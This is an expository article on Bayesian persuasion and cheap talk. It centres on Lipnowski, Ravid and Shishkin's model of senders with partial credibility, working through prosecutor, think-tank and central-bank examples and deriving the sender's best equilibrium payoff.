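# Persuasion with weakened commitment: senders who can change the message after seeing the state

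## Persuasion with a binding announcement and with none

Information design is a branch of game theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision by controlling what the other learns. The sender (she) supplies the information, and the receiver (he) makes the decision. His best choice depends on a fact he cannot observe, called the state, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a drug works. Both parties start with the same belief about the state, called the prior. The sender transmits a message, and the receiver revises his belief to a posterior and takes the action that is best for him given that posterior. She cannot pay or threaten him, so she can influence him only through information.

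The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. He revises his belief by Bayes's rule, under which the posterior probability of a state after a message is the probability that the state and the message occur together, divided by the overall probability of the message. How far a message changes his belief therefore depends on how often the sender would send it in each state. A signal structure specifies the probability of every message in each state.

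How well a sender can persuade depends heavily on whether she can bind herself to a signal structure before she learns the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a sender who can in *Bayesian Persuasion*, and economists now use that title for the whole class of models. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied the opposite case, cheap talk, in which the sender learns the state first and then picks any message. Her choice of message does not directly affect her payoff, and nobody checks whether it is true. Models of partial commitment lie between these two cases and use tools from both.

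### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if the judge acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Such preferences are state-independent; some papers call them transparent motives. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so he convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 he is indifferent, and by convention he does what the sender prefers. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

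The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires her to report the full outcome of the investigation. If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If it reveals everything, he convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the judge hears "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, his posterior probability of guilt after that message is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough for him to convict all 60. He acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. The prosecutor doubles her convictions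 even though the judge knows exactly how she designed the investigation.

No other investigation wins her as many convictions. If "guilty" covered a larger share of the innocent, the posterior would fall below 0.5 and she would lose every conviction. If it covered a smaller share, she would win fewer convictions. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. He gets 70 out of 100 verdicts right, as many as if he had acquitted everybody without listening.

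A sender, bound or not, can spread out the receiver's posteriors, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Little (2023) explains why in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. If the receiver expected a message to raise his belief on average, he should have raised it already.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a bound sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. In the signal structure that produces it, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior probability of that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. For the message "guilty" and an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7. The sender can therefore choose directly which posteriors to induce and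 how often.

### The same prosecutor with nothing to hold her

Now suppose the prosecutor announces the same rule, but no law compels her to follow it. She learns whether each defendant is guilty before she speaks, and she can say whatever she likes. Suppose also that the judge trusts her to follow the rule and convicts whenever he hears "guilty".

She has no reason to depart from the rule when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, the rule requires her to report "innocent" four times in seven, but that report brings an acquittal and a payoff of 0, while reporting "guilty" brings a conviction and a payoff of 1. She will therefore report "guilty" for all 40 defendants whom the rule would have cleared. The judge then hears "guilty" in all 100 cases, so the report carries no information, his posterior stays at 0.3, and he acquits everyone.

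A more modest announcement would not help her. In equilibrium each side does the best it can against the other, and the judge's beliefs match what the prosecutor does. If one message led to conviction more often than another, she would never send the other, so every message she sends must carry the same chance of conviction. But the judge's posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves him at 0.3 or lower, where he always acquits. The chance of conviction is therefore zero after every message. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare the two results and report that the bound prosecutor wins convictions 60 percent of the time and the unbound one never does.

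The judge may also be worse off when the announcement isn't binding. If a prosecutor wanted to promise complete honesty and could be held to it, the judge would decide all 100 cases correctly, instead of the 70 he gets right without a binding promise.

In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, because a sender who is ignored has no reason to be informative, and a receiver has no reason to pay attention to uninformative messages. Some cheap-talk games also have informative equilibria, so results in this field usually describe the sender-optimal equilibrium, which gives the sender her highest payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a binding announcement removes the problem of babbling, because the announced signal structure fixes what each message means.

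### Sloping segments and flat ones

Both results for the prosecutor can be read from a graph of the sender's value function. For each belief the receiver might hold, this function gives the highest payoff the sender can get when he responds optimally to that belief. With two states, a belief is a single number, so the function is easy to draw. The prosecutor's value function is a step function, equal to 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

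Each posterior that a bound sender's signal structure induces corresponds to a point on this graph. Her expected payoff is the weighted average of the points' heights, and the prior is the average of their horizontal positions with the same weights. If there are two posteriors, her payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the straight segment joining the two points. She can choose any posteriors that average to the prior, so she can use any segment that passes over it. The highest payoff she can get at each prior is given by the concavification of the value function, which is the lowest concave function lying on or above it. It has the shape of a string pulled taut over the graph. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had earlier used the same construction to study repeated games.

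For the prosecutor, the string rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the 60 percent computed above. The ends of the sloping part are the two posteriors her investigation induces, certain innocence (belief 0) and an even chance of guilt (belief 0.5).

An unbound sender cannot use that sloped segment. Its lower end gives her 0 and its upper end gives her 1, so once she knows the state she will always send the message that leads to the upper end. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that any unbound sender with state-independent preferences must be indifferent among all the messages she sends. She cares only about the action that follows, so she ranks the available messages in the same order in every state. If two messages gave her different payoffs, she would never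 send the worse one. On the graph, she can therefore join only points of equal height, while a bound sender can also join points of different heights.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the unbound sender's best payoff is the quasiconcavification of the value function, the lowest quasiconcave function on or above it. A function is quasiconcave if, anywhere between two points, it is at least as high as the lower of the two. With two states, its graph therefore has no valleys, and quasiconcavification fills each valley up to its lower rim. The prosecutor's step function never falls, so it has no valley to fill, and its value at 0.3 stays at 0.

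A sender may gain from moving the receiver's belief in either direction. The two gains often differ, and then it is less obvious how an unbound sender could secure even the smaller one. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2, or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform if he is more than 3/4 sure that it is the good one, and at exactly 3/4 he is indifferent between that reform and the status quo. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo, whichever reform is good. If it stays silent, the lawmaker keeps the status quo.

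Honest advice is not an equilibrium here, because if the lawmaker passed whatever the think tank recommended, it would always recommend reform 2. The think tank can solve this by making a recommendation of reform 2 less convincing. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also in 1/3 of the cases where reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker exactly 3/4 sure that reform 2 is good. This makes him indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo, so he can do each half the time. The think tank then expects a payoff of 1 from recommending reform 2. Recommending reform 1 also yields 1, because that recommendation still proves that reform 1 is good. The think tank therefore has no reason to deviate, and communication raises its payoff from 0 to 1.

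In general, suppose some signal structure guarantees the sender at least a certain payoff whichever message comes up, and suppose this payoff is no lower than what she gets from silence. Then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives her exactly that payoff, because she can make any message that would give her a higher payoff less informative. She cannot raise the payoff from a message that gives her too little, so her best cheap-talk payoff is the highest minimum payoff across messages that any signal structure can guarantee.

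If the think tank could commit to its rule for choosing messages, its expected payoff would be 5/3 instead of 1. It would use the same signal structure, recommending reform 2 in two cases out of three, but the lawmaker could pass reform 2 every time it was recommended. Without commitment, he has to turn down half of those recommendations, because otherwise the think tank would always recommend reform 2. The value of commitment to the sender is the gap between the concavification and the quasiconcavification, which is 2/3 here and zero for some priors and preferences.

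### A random rule and an unreliable one

The randomness in the prosecutor's example comes from the probability 3/7 in the rule she announces. She chooses this number in advance because it serves her. It works only because she cannot interfere once the investigation has produced its result for a particular defendant.

Under partial commitment, the message may not come from the signal structure that the sender announced. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) call this structure the official report, which can be as random as the sender likes. Her credibility, χ (the Greek letter chi), is the probability that the receiver's message comes from the official report. With probability 1 − χ, she learns the state and chooses the message herself, which makes it an influenced report. The receiver sees the message but not its origin. The model becomes Bayesian persuasion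 when χ is 1 and cheap talk when χ is 0.

A random reporting rule is easy to confuse with weak credibility because both can produce the same pattern of reports. A judge who learns that 3/7 of innocent defendants are reported as guilty cannot tell from this figure whether the prosecutor is following a rule that prescribes that rate or overriding a fully truthful rule in 3/7 of all cases. But the prosecutor chooses how random her rule is, whereas her credibility depends on her institutions and she has to take it as given. Her wishes in a particular case also have no effect on a report generated by the rule, while they fully determine an influenced report.

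### Reasons to doubt the binding

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that their commitment assumption is strong, and they list settings where they think it is a reasonable approximation. The law binds some senders, such as prosecutors, who violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, as the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland*. A school can fix a coarse grading policy, and a ratings agency can fix a procedure for scoring hospitals. Medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients if they want a major journal to consider it. In Little's view, full commitment is a stretch for most conversations between individuals but more plausible for durable institutions, such as a media outlet with standing guidance on how much criticism of the government to allow.

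The commitment assumption combines several conditions that can fail separately. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, list three: the receiver knows what information the sender set out to gather, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fabricate or misreport it. A drug company that runs several trials and submits only some of them violates the first two conditions without fabricating anything.

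Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank, with publicly stated data and methods. The firm reads the report she announced unless the bank gives in to her private pressure, in which case the firm reads whatever she wants it to read. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, reviewed country-level reports on 118 central banks for the years 2010 to 2018 and found that about 10 percent reportedly faced political pressure in an average year. According to Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy*, around 15 percent of the banks in a 2025 benchmarking exercise had faced such pressure or had other concerns about their independence. Neither figure measures how often reports are altered, and pressuring a bank over interest rates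 is different from rewriting its forecasts.

Moody's, a ratings agency, did not always follow its published standards for rating securities. It is paid by the issuers of those securities, who benefit from high ratings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody’s*, the firm acknowledged in 2017 that from 2004 it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some securities with the top rating, Aaa. In 2006 it formally authorised that standard, or a still more lenient one, for all Aaa structured finance securities. It published nothing about this for the general market, although many issuers and arrangers knew. The case fits the theory closely but not perfectly, because the receiver in the model knows the odds that the sender has departed from her rule and discounts her message accordingly,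 while many investors apparently assumed that Moody's was following its own methods.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call clinical trials an especially clear example, because researchers register the design in advance and a departure from it makes the study invalid. In practice, researchers have been less strict. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined a random sample of 292 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. After the trial had started, 55 percent changed the primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment, and 23 percent made a major change, such as dropping a primary outcome or promoting a secondary one. Researchers can have sound scientific reasons for this, and Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized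 Clinical Trials*, caution that a discrepancy does not by itself establish bias. But readers seldom had the chance to judge, because only two of the 161 trials with a change disclosed it in the published article. In 41 of the 292 trials, the article matched the latest registry entry because the researchers had already altered the entry, so comparing the two would not have revealed the change.

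## The game in which a report may be secretly rewritten

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's game begins when the sender publicly announces her official report. Chance then determines the state and, independently, whether the report stands, which it does with probability χ. If it stands, it generates the message. If it does not, the sender privately learns the state and sends whatever message she likes, without penalty. The receiver sees the message but not its source, then takes an action. The sender's payoff does not depend on the state. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) studies a version in which it may.

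Both players know the prior and χ. Only the sender learns whether she can interfere, and she learns this after making the announcement. There are finitely many states and actions, and enough messages that their number never limits her. Lipnowski and colleagues show that she can reach her best payoff with one message per action, so a prosecutor who wants a conviction needs only "guilty" and "innocent".

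### What counts as an equilibrium

An equilibrium has four components. The first is the official report ξ, which gives the probability ξ(m|θ) of message m in state θ. The second is the sender's influencing strategy σ, which gives the corresponding probability σ(m|θ) when she chooses the message herself. The other two are the receiver's posterior and his action, possibly random, after each message. These components must satisfy three conditions.

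1. Bayes's rule: the posterior probability of state θ after message m is μ(θ) × [χ ξ(m|θ) + (1 − χ) σ(m|θ)], divided by the sum of that expression over all states. Here μ(θ) is the prior probability of θ.
2. Receiver optimality: after every message, the receiver takes only actions that maximise his expected payoff given his posterior.
3. Sender optimality: in every state, an influencing sender uses only messages that maximise her expected payoff, given how the receiver responds to each.

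The expression in square brackets is a mixture of official and influenced reports, weighted by credibility, so influenced reports also change how the receiver interprets an honest official message. As in cheap talk, the same messages are best for the sender in every state, although her choice among equally good messages may depend on the state.

The equilibrium conditions do not require the announcement itself to be optimal. Lipnowski and colleagues explain in a 2018 draft that they look only for the sender's favourite equilibrium, where the announcement is automatically optimal. If another announcement led to an equilibrium that gave her a higher payoff, the first equilibrium would not be her favourite.

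In the draft, the sender also announced a research plan and a separate rule for reporting its outcome, and an influencing sender saw only that outcome. Her best payoff is the same as in the published game, where she sees the state itself.

### The prosecutor's threshold

Consider again the prosecutor with 30 guilty and 70 innocent defendants, whose judge convicts at a posterior of 0.5 or more. Suppose her credibility is 0.8 and she announces the investigation that was best under full commitment, which reports 3/7 of the innocent as guilty.

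The official report stands in 80 cases, 24 with a guilty defendant and 56 with an innocent one. It returns "guilty" for all 24 guilty defendants and for 24 of the innocent ones. In the other 20 cases the prosecutor chooses the message. If "guilty" brings convictions, she will send it every time, which adds 6 guilty defendants and 14 innocent ones. The judge would then hear "guilty" for 30 guilty and 38 innocent defendants. His posterior probability of guilt would be 30/68, or about 0.44, so he would acquit them all. A judge who wrongly believed that nobody could change the report would convict all 68.

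The prosecutor can repair this by announcing a stricter investigation. If the official report returns "guilty" for only 2/7 of the innocent, it accounts for 16 false reports of guilt instead of 24. She adds 14 herself, for a total of 30, the same as under full commitment. The judge's posterior after "guilty" returns to 0.5, and the prosecutor wins 60 convictions.

As the sender's credibility falls, the official report has to become stricter, until it is completely truthful and she can't make it any stricter.

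| Credibility | Official rate of false "guilty" reports among the innocent | False reports from the official report | False reports from the prosecutor | Most convictions she can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 16 | 14 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The judge believes a report of guilt only if at least 40 of the 70 innocent defendants are cleared. The prosecutor never clears anyone when she chooses the message, so defendants are cleared only when the official report stands. It must therefore stand in at least 40/70 of the cases, which is the limit of 4/7.

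The same reasoning works for any prior probability of guilt μ and any conviction threshold q above μ, however many messages are available. Suppose that some message leads to conviction with positive probability. An influencing prosecutor sends only the messages with the highest chance of conviction, which can be called the favourable ones. The judge convicts only at a posterior of q or more, so the probability of guilt, given that a favourable message has arrived, must be at least q. But an innocent defendant gets a favourable message with probability at least 1 − χ, and a guilty one with probability at most 1. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after a favourable message is therefore at most

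μ / [μ + (1 − μ)(1 − χ)].

This is at least q only if

χ ≥ (q − μ) / [q(1 − μ)].

The right-hand side is the threshold χ*. When χ is at or above χ*, the prosecutor announces a report that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share 1 − χ*/χ of the innocent. She then wins a conviction with probability μ/q, as she would under full commitment. When χ is below χ*, she wins no convictions, whatever she announces.

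The credibility the prosecutor needs depends heavily on how far the judge initially is from convicting. If the prior were 0.45 instead of 0.3, she would need a credibility of only 2/11, or about 0.18. If the prior stayed at 0.3 but the judge had to be 90 percent sure to convict, she would need about 0.95. A judge who convicts only when he is certain cannot be persuaded at any credibility below 1, because there is always a chance that the prosecutor wrote the report of guilt herself.

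With more actions or states, the sender's best payoff can also fall between these extremes, and finding it requires a general formula. The two-state, two-action case is simple enough for a laboratory experiment, and Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) ran one in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*.

### A sender who already knows she can interfere

In the model, the sender announces the official report before she learns whether she will be able to override it. In practice, she may already know. For example, a head of state who has just appointed a loyal ally to run the central bank has a fair idea of whether the bank will do what she asks. Her choice of official report might then reveal whether she can override it.

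Lipnowski and colleagues analyse a version in which the sender learns whether she can interfere before she announces anything. They prove that her best equilibrium payoff, averaged over the cases in which she can and cannot interfere, is unchanged.

The prosecutor's case shows why it makes no difference if she knows early whether she can interfere. Suppose again that χ is 0.8. If a prosecutor who could interfere announced a different investigation from one who could not, the judge would know she could interfere and would acquit everyone. She does better by copying the other's announcement, so both announce the investigation with a false-report rate of 2/7, and the judge learns nothing from the announcement.

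The prosecutor who cannot interfere wins 40 of her 80 cases, or 50 percent. She would win 60 percent if the judge knew that she could not interfere, but she has no way to prove it, because a prosecutor who can interfere would imitate any announcement that won convictions. The prosecutor who can interfere wins all 20 of her cases, so together they still win 60 of the 100.

Early knowledge does not help when χ is below the 4/7 threshold either. The judge may attach different credibility to different announcements, but the average must equal χ, so at least one announcement would have credibility below 4/7 and win no convictions. A prosecutor who could interfere would sometimes make that announcement, but she would switch to another if any other won convictions.

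### Credibility that varies with the state

The basic game also assumes that credibility is the same in every state. Lipnowski and colleagues note that this is often unrealistic. For example, an autocrat may be more likely to interfere with the media when the economy is rich in resources. Their results also hold, with small changes, when χ depends on the state.

For the prosecutor, credibility matters only when the defendant is innocent. When the defendant is guilty, the official report is "guilty" and the prosecutor would send the same message, so rewriting changes nothing. When the defendant is innocent, the official report must stand with probability at least 4/7. An institution that resisted pressure only in innocent cases would therefore serve her as well as one that always resisted it.

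Shishkin's *Essays in Information Economics* (2020) includes an earlier version of the work with Lipnowski and Ravid that develops this point. In one application, a sender issues a public report to a large population, and each person chooses whether to take the action she wants. People differ in how good the state must be before they will act. The sender gains when her institution's credibility is concentrated in bad states, where she is most tempted to interfere.

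In another version of the model in the same chapter, the sender publicly chooses the institution's credibility in each state before she learns the state, at a cost that rises with average credibility. In the application with a large population, she always chooses an institution that is immune to her influence in bad states and completely open to it in good ones. The prosecutor would choose a credibility of 4/7 in innocent cases and zero in guilty ones, an average of only 0.4, provided the cost was less than the value of the convictions. A small increase in the cost of credibility never causes a large drop in the sender's payoff, whereas a small decrease in a fixed χ can, as it does at the threshold.

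### Whether she gets her favourite equilibrium

The 60 convictions are the most the prosecutor can win in equilibrium. This result depends on the convention that the judge convicts when his posterior is exactly 0.5. If he acquitted at that posterior, she would win no convictions with the same investigation.

A fully bound prosecutor can remedy this by announcing a false-report rate slightly below 3/7. The posterior after "guilty" then rises slightly above 0.5, so the judge must convict. The prosecutor can get as close to 60 convictions as she likes this way. No equilibrium can give her fewer than 60, because she would switch to such an announcement.

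In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) study when this remedy works in general. They compare the usual value function, which assumes that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, with one that assumes he breaks them against her. Under full commitment, her equilibrium payoffs fill the interval between the concavifications of the two functions at the prior, so her payoff is unique when these coincide. With finitely many states and actions, and a prior that rules out no state, her payoff is unique if every action the receiver might take is his only best action at some belief. The sender can then break a tie by supplying slightly different information. Almost all specifications of the receiver's payoffs meet this condition.

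The exceptions involve ties that information cannot break. In the paper's example, the judge can choose acquittal, a life sentence or the death penalty, and he considers the two sentences equally good for a guilty defendant. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from the death penalty, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in her favour, her best investigation leads to a life sentence half the time and gives her 0.5. If he breaks them against her, the same investigation gives her −0.5, so she prefers to reveal nothing and get 0. Making him more certain of guilt does not help her, because he is indifferent between the two sentences whatever he believes about the defendant's guilt.

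Lipnowski and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the sender's favourite equilibrium is harder to justify when she cannot fully control her own report, since she may also be less able to lead the receiver to that equilibrium. They therefore drop the assumption and let her credibility, χ, approach 1. Her lowest equilibrium payoff then approaches her lowest payoff under full commitment. If her full-commitment payoff is unique, a sender with nearly full credibility gets nearly that payoff in every equilibrium.

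For credibility further from 1, they show only that neither her highest nor her lowest equilibrium payoff exceeds its full-commitment counterpart. This leaves open how far a payoff can fall below its counterpart, and in the prosecutor's game the gap can be very large.

Suppose χ is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 4/7, and the prosecutor announces a truthful investigation. The official report stands for 18 guilty and 42 innocent defendants, and she chooses the message for the other 12 guilty and 28 innocent ones. If she always sends "guilty", the judge hears it for 30 guilty and 28 innocent defendants and convicts all 58. But suppose he instead acquits after either message. She then gains nothing by choosing one message over the other, so she might report all 28 innocent defendants as guilty and 3 of the 12 guilty ones as innocent. The judge now hears "guilty" for 27 guilty and 28 innocent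 defendants, so he is right to acquit. All three equilibrium conditions hold, and she gets no convictions. Announcing a stricter investigation would not help, because this one is already truthful.

This equilibrium is somewhat contrived because it requires her to clear a few guilty defendants for no benefit. It would disappear if she sent "guilty" whenever she was indifferent, but the three conditions do not require this.

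With higher credibility she can protect herself. At χ = 0.8, she can announce an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 24 guilty defendants it covers and slightly fewer than 10 of the 56 innocent ones. She controls the report in the other 20 cases. Even if she reported all 14 innocent defendants there as guilty and none of the 6 guilty ones, the judge would still think guilt more likely than not after hearing "guilty". He therefore has to convict, so she sends "guilty" in all 20 cases and wins nearly 54 convictions. This is about 6 fewer than the 60 she could win in her favourite equilibrium. At χ = 0.95 she gives up only about 1.5. At 0.7 or below, no announcement can guarantee her any convictions, although between 4/7 and 0.7 her favourite equilibrium still gives her 60.

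## How to compute the best payoff a partly credible sender can get

The prosecutor gets either as many convictions as one with full commitment or none at all. When the receiver has more than two options, a sender with weak credibility may lose only part of the benefit of commitment. The main theorem of Lipnowski and colleagues gives the sender's best equilibrium payoff for any finite number of states and actions.

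The central bank example illustrates the problem the theorem solves. A firm can invest 0, 1 (a small investment) or 2 (a large one), and the payoff of the head of state (the leader) equals the investment. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. In a good economy the firm earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy it loses 1 from a large investment and 1/4 from a small one. If the firm believes that the economy is good with probability p, it expects 2p − 1 from a large investment and p − 1/4 from a small one. It therefore makes a large investment when p is above 3/4, a small one when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none when p is below 1/4. At 1/4 and 3/4 it is indifferent and can choose the larger amount, which the leader prefers.

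A firm that hears nothing invests 1. A fully bound leader can raise average investment to 3/2 with a report that returns "high" for 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones, and "medium" for the rest. The firm's posterior is then 3/4 after "high", when it invests 2, and 1/4 after "medium", when it invests 1. The two messages are equally frequent, so the average is 3/2. A leader with no commitment gets 1. Cheap talk could help her only if her value function dipped between two higher points, and it never falls as p rises.

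The firm cannot tell official reports from influenced ones, so a leader who influences the report can send any message the official report uses, and this changes what the message means. As a result, the most a leader with credibility χ can get may differ from the weighted average of the payoffs 3/2 and 1, with weight χ on 3/2 and 1 − χ on 1. At χ = 0.6 the average is 1.3, but the most she can get is 1. At χ = 0.8 the average is 1.4, and she can get 1.5.

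### Sorting messages by what they earn

In any equilibrium, the favourable messages are those that give the sender the highest payoff, as in the prosecutor's case, and all others are unfavourable. A sender who chooses the message herself sends only favourable ones, so every unfavourable message comes from the official report, which may also produce favourable ones.

Lipnowski and colleagues describe this division with three quantities:

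- k is the overall probability of an unfavourable message.
- γ (gamma) is the receiver's average posterior after favourable messages, weighted by how often each occurs.
- β (beta) is his average posterior after unfavourable messages, weighted in the same way.

Each average is the belief the receiver would hold if he learned only whether the message was favourable (γ) or unfavourable (β). In the prosecutor's best equilibrium at a credibility of 4/7 or more, "guilty" is the only favourable message and "innocent" the only unfavourable one, so γ is 0.5, β is 0 and k is 0.4. If a group contains several messages, the receiver's posteriors after those messages are spread around the group's average.

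We can then treat each group as a smaller communication game with its own prior, γ for the favourable messages and β for the unfavourable ones. Known results for cheap talk and full commitment give an upper bound on the sender's payoff in each game.

### A ceiling for each group

All favourable messages give the sender the same payoff. This is exactly the condition an unbound sender with state-independent preferences must meet, so the favourable messages form a cheap-talk equilibrium of a game whose prior is γ. The quasiconcavification theorem, which *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) restates in compact form, holds for any prior, including γ. The payoff from a favourable message is therefore at most Q(γ), where Q is the quasiconcavification of the value function.

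Unfavourable messages may give the sender different payoffs, because she never has to choose them once she knows the state. Their average payoff is at most the concavification of the value function at β, but this bound is too loose. The concavification may rely on beliefs at which the sender would get more than she does from a favourable message. No equilibrium can contain a message that induces such a belief, because an influencing sender would switch to it.

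Lipnowski and colleagues therefore cap the value function before concavifying it. The capped function is the smaller of v(p) and Q(γ), where v(p) is the sender's value when the receiver's belief is p. The average payoff from unfavourable messages is at most Cᵧ(β), where Cᵧ is the concavification of the capped function.

The weighted-average guess for the leader goes wrong here. Suppose that χ is 0.6, the official report follows the full-commitment rule, and an influencing leader always sends a separate message, "no comment". After "no comment", the firm keeps its prior of 1/2 and invests 1. If "no comment" is the favourable group and the official messages are the unfavourable group, γ and β are both 1/2 and k is 0.6. The uncapped concavification is 3/2 at a belief of 1/2, so the total is 0.6 × 3/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3.

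But an influencing leader would not send "no comment" for a payoff of 1 when "high" would bring her 2. Capping the function at Q(1/2) = 1 corrects this error. The capped function is 0 below a belief of 1/4 and 1 everywhere else, so its concavification at 1/2 is 1, and the total falls to 1.

### The theorem and its two constraints

Together the two ceilings limit the sender's payoff in any equilibrium to

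k Cᵧ(β) + (1 − k) Q(γ).

The theorem states that her best equilibrium payoff is the largest value this expression can take, when β and γ range over all beliefs and k over all numbers from 0 to 1, subject to two constraints:

1. Splitting: kβ + (1 − k)γ = μ, where μ is the prior.
2. Credibility: (1 − k)γ(θ) ≥ (1 − χ)μ(θ) in every state θ.

The splitting constraint is the rule that posteriors average to the prior, applied to groups of messages. If favourable messages make the firm more optimistic than its prior, unfavourable ones must make it more pessimistic. For a given γ, the firm's pessimism after unfavourable messages must also grow as favourable messages become more frequent.

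The left-hand side of the credibility constraint is the probability that the state is θ and the message is favourable. The right-hand side is the probability that the state is θ and the sender writes the message herself. She always writes a favourable message, so in every state favourable messages must arrive at least as often as she writes the message herself.

Combining the two constraints lets us rewrite the credibility constraint as kβ(θ) ≤ χμ(θ) in every state. Unfavourable messages come only from official reports, so they can't be more common than official reports in any state. Summing over the states gives k ≤ χ.

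The formula also reproduces the two extreme cases. With full credibility, the credibility constraint does not restrict the sender, so she can set k to 1 and β to the prior, and choose for γ a belief at which her value is highest, so that the cap does not lower her payoff. Her payoff is then the concavification at the prior. With no credibility, the constraint forces k to be 0 and γ to equal the prior, so her payoff is Q(μ), the best cheap-talk payoff.

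For values in between, the constraints limit how far favourable messages can move the receiver. In any state, a favourable message arrives with probability between 1 − χ and 1, since the sender interferes with probability 1 − χ. Learning that a message is favourable can therefore multiply the odds of one state against another by at most 1/(1 − χ). At a credibility of 2/3 the factor is 3, which is just enough to take the firm from even odds to odds of 3 to 1, a belief of 3/4. The prosecutor has to take the judge from odds of 3 to 7 to even odds, which requires a factor of 7/3, so her threshold is 4/7.

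In their 2018 draft, Lipnowski and colleagues draw the two constraints as a box. With two states, they plot the probability of one state on the horizontal axis and that of the other on the vertical axis. The prior is the upper right corner of the box, and the prior multiplied by 1 − χ is the lower left corner. The point (1 − k)γ must lie inside the box, and its direction from the origin determines γ. With full credibility, the lower left corner is at the origin, so γ can be any belief. As credibility falls, the box shrinks towards the prior, which limits γ to beliefs close to the prior.

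The draft also simplifies the search by showing that, for any given γ, the sender can make k as large as the credibility constraint allows without lowering her payoff. To raise k, she moves some of the probability of favourable messages into the unfavourable group, in the same proportions across states, so that the average belief after the remaining favourable messages is still γ. The part she moves can yield as high a payoff as before, and it faces a looser constraint, since an unfavourable message's payoff only has to stay within a maximum, while a favourable message's payoff must equal that of the other favourable messages. She can continue until the official report sends no favourable messages in at least one state.

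This leaves only γ to choose. Once γ is chosen, the credibility constraint determines k, and the splitting constraint determines β. With two states, the result can be drawn on the graph of the value function as a straight segment from height Cᵧ(β) at belief β to height Q(γ) at belief γ. The sender's payoff is the height of this segment at the prior.

### How the sender reaches the bound

The argument so far shows only that no equilibrium can give the sender more than the formula's value. To prove that some equilibrium gives her that much, Lipnowski and colleagues take the best β, γ and k and combine two solutions. One is a cheap-talk equilibrium for a game with prior γ, which supplies the favourable messages. The other is a full-commitment solution for a game with prior β and the capped value function, which supplies the unfavourable ones.

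When the sender influences the report, she follows the cheap-talk equilibrium. In state θ, the official report is an unfavourable message with probability kβ(θ) / [χμ(θ)], and otherwise it follows the cheap-talk equilibrium too. The credibility constraint ensures that this probability never exceeds 1. When the receiver applies Bayes's rule to the mixture of official and influenced reports, he reaches the same posteriors as in the two separate solutions, so the same responses remain best for him. The sender has no reason to change her influenced reports, since all favourable messages give her the same payoff and unfavourable ones give her no more.

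The construction needs an adjustment because the cap limits the payoff in the formula but not the receiver's response. The full-commitment solution might include a message after which the receiver's response would give the sender more than Q(γ), and an influencing sender would then want to send that message. The sender can prevent this by designing the official report so that the message is less informative, which moves the belief it induces back towards β. At some point along the way, the receiver becomes indifferent between actions and can mix them so that the sender gets exactly Q(γ).

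This repair does not lower her payoff, because the message's value in the formula was already only Q(γ), and she can send a less informative message more often. The repair works only if the sender's value at β itself is below Q(γ). If it is not, the quasiconcavification at the prior is at least Q(γ), because the prior lies between β and γ. Cheap talk alone then gives her a payoff as high as any the formula could yield.

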